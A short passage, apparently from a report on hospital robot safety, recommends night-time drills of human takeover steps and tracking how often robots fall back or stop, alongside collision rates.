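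Staff also need practice. If step 4 of ARC-2 gives a qualified person 30 seconds to take over, the hospital should test this at three in the morning, when the only qualified person may be two floors away. It should also record how often the robots use their exits and fallbacks in ordinary work. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting this figure alongside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't much use. If a robot fails a drill, it shouldn't do that task again until engineers have corrected the exit and repeated the drill.
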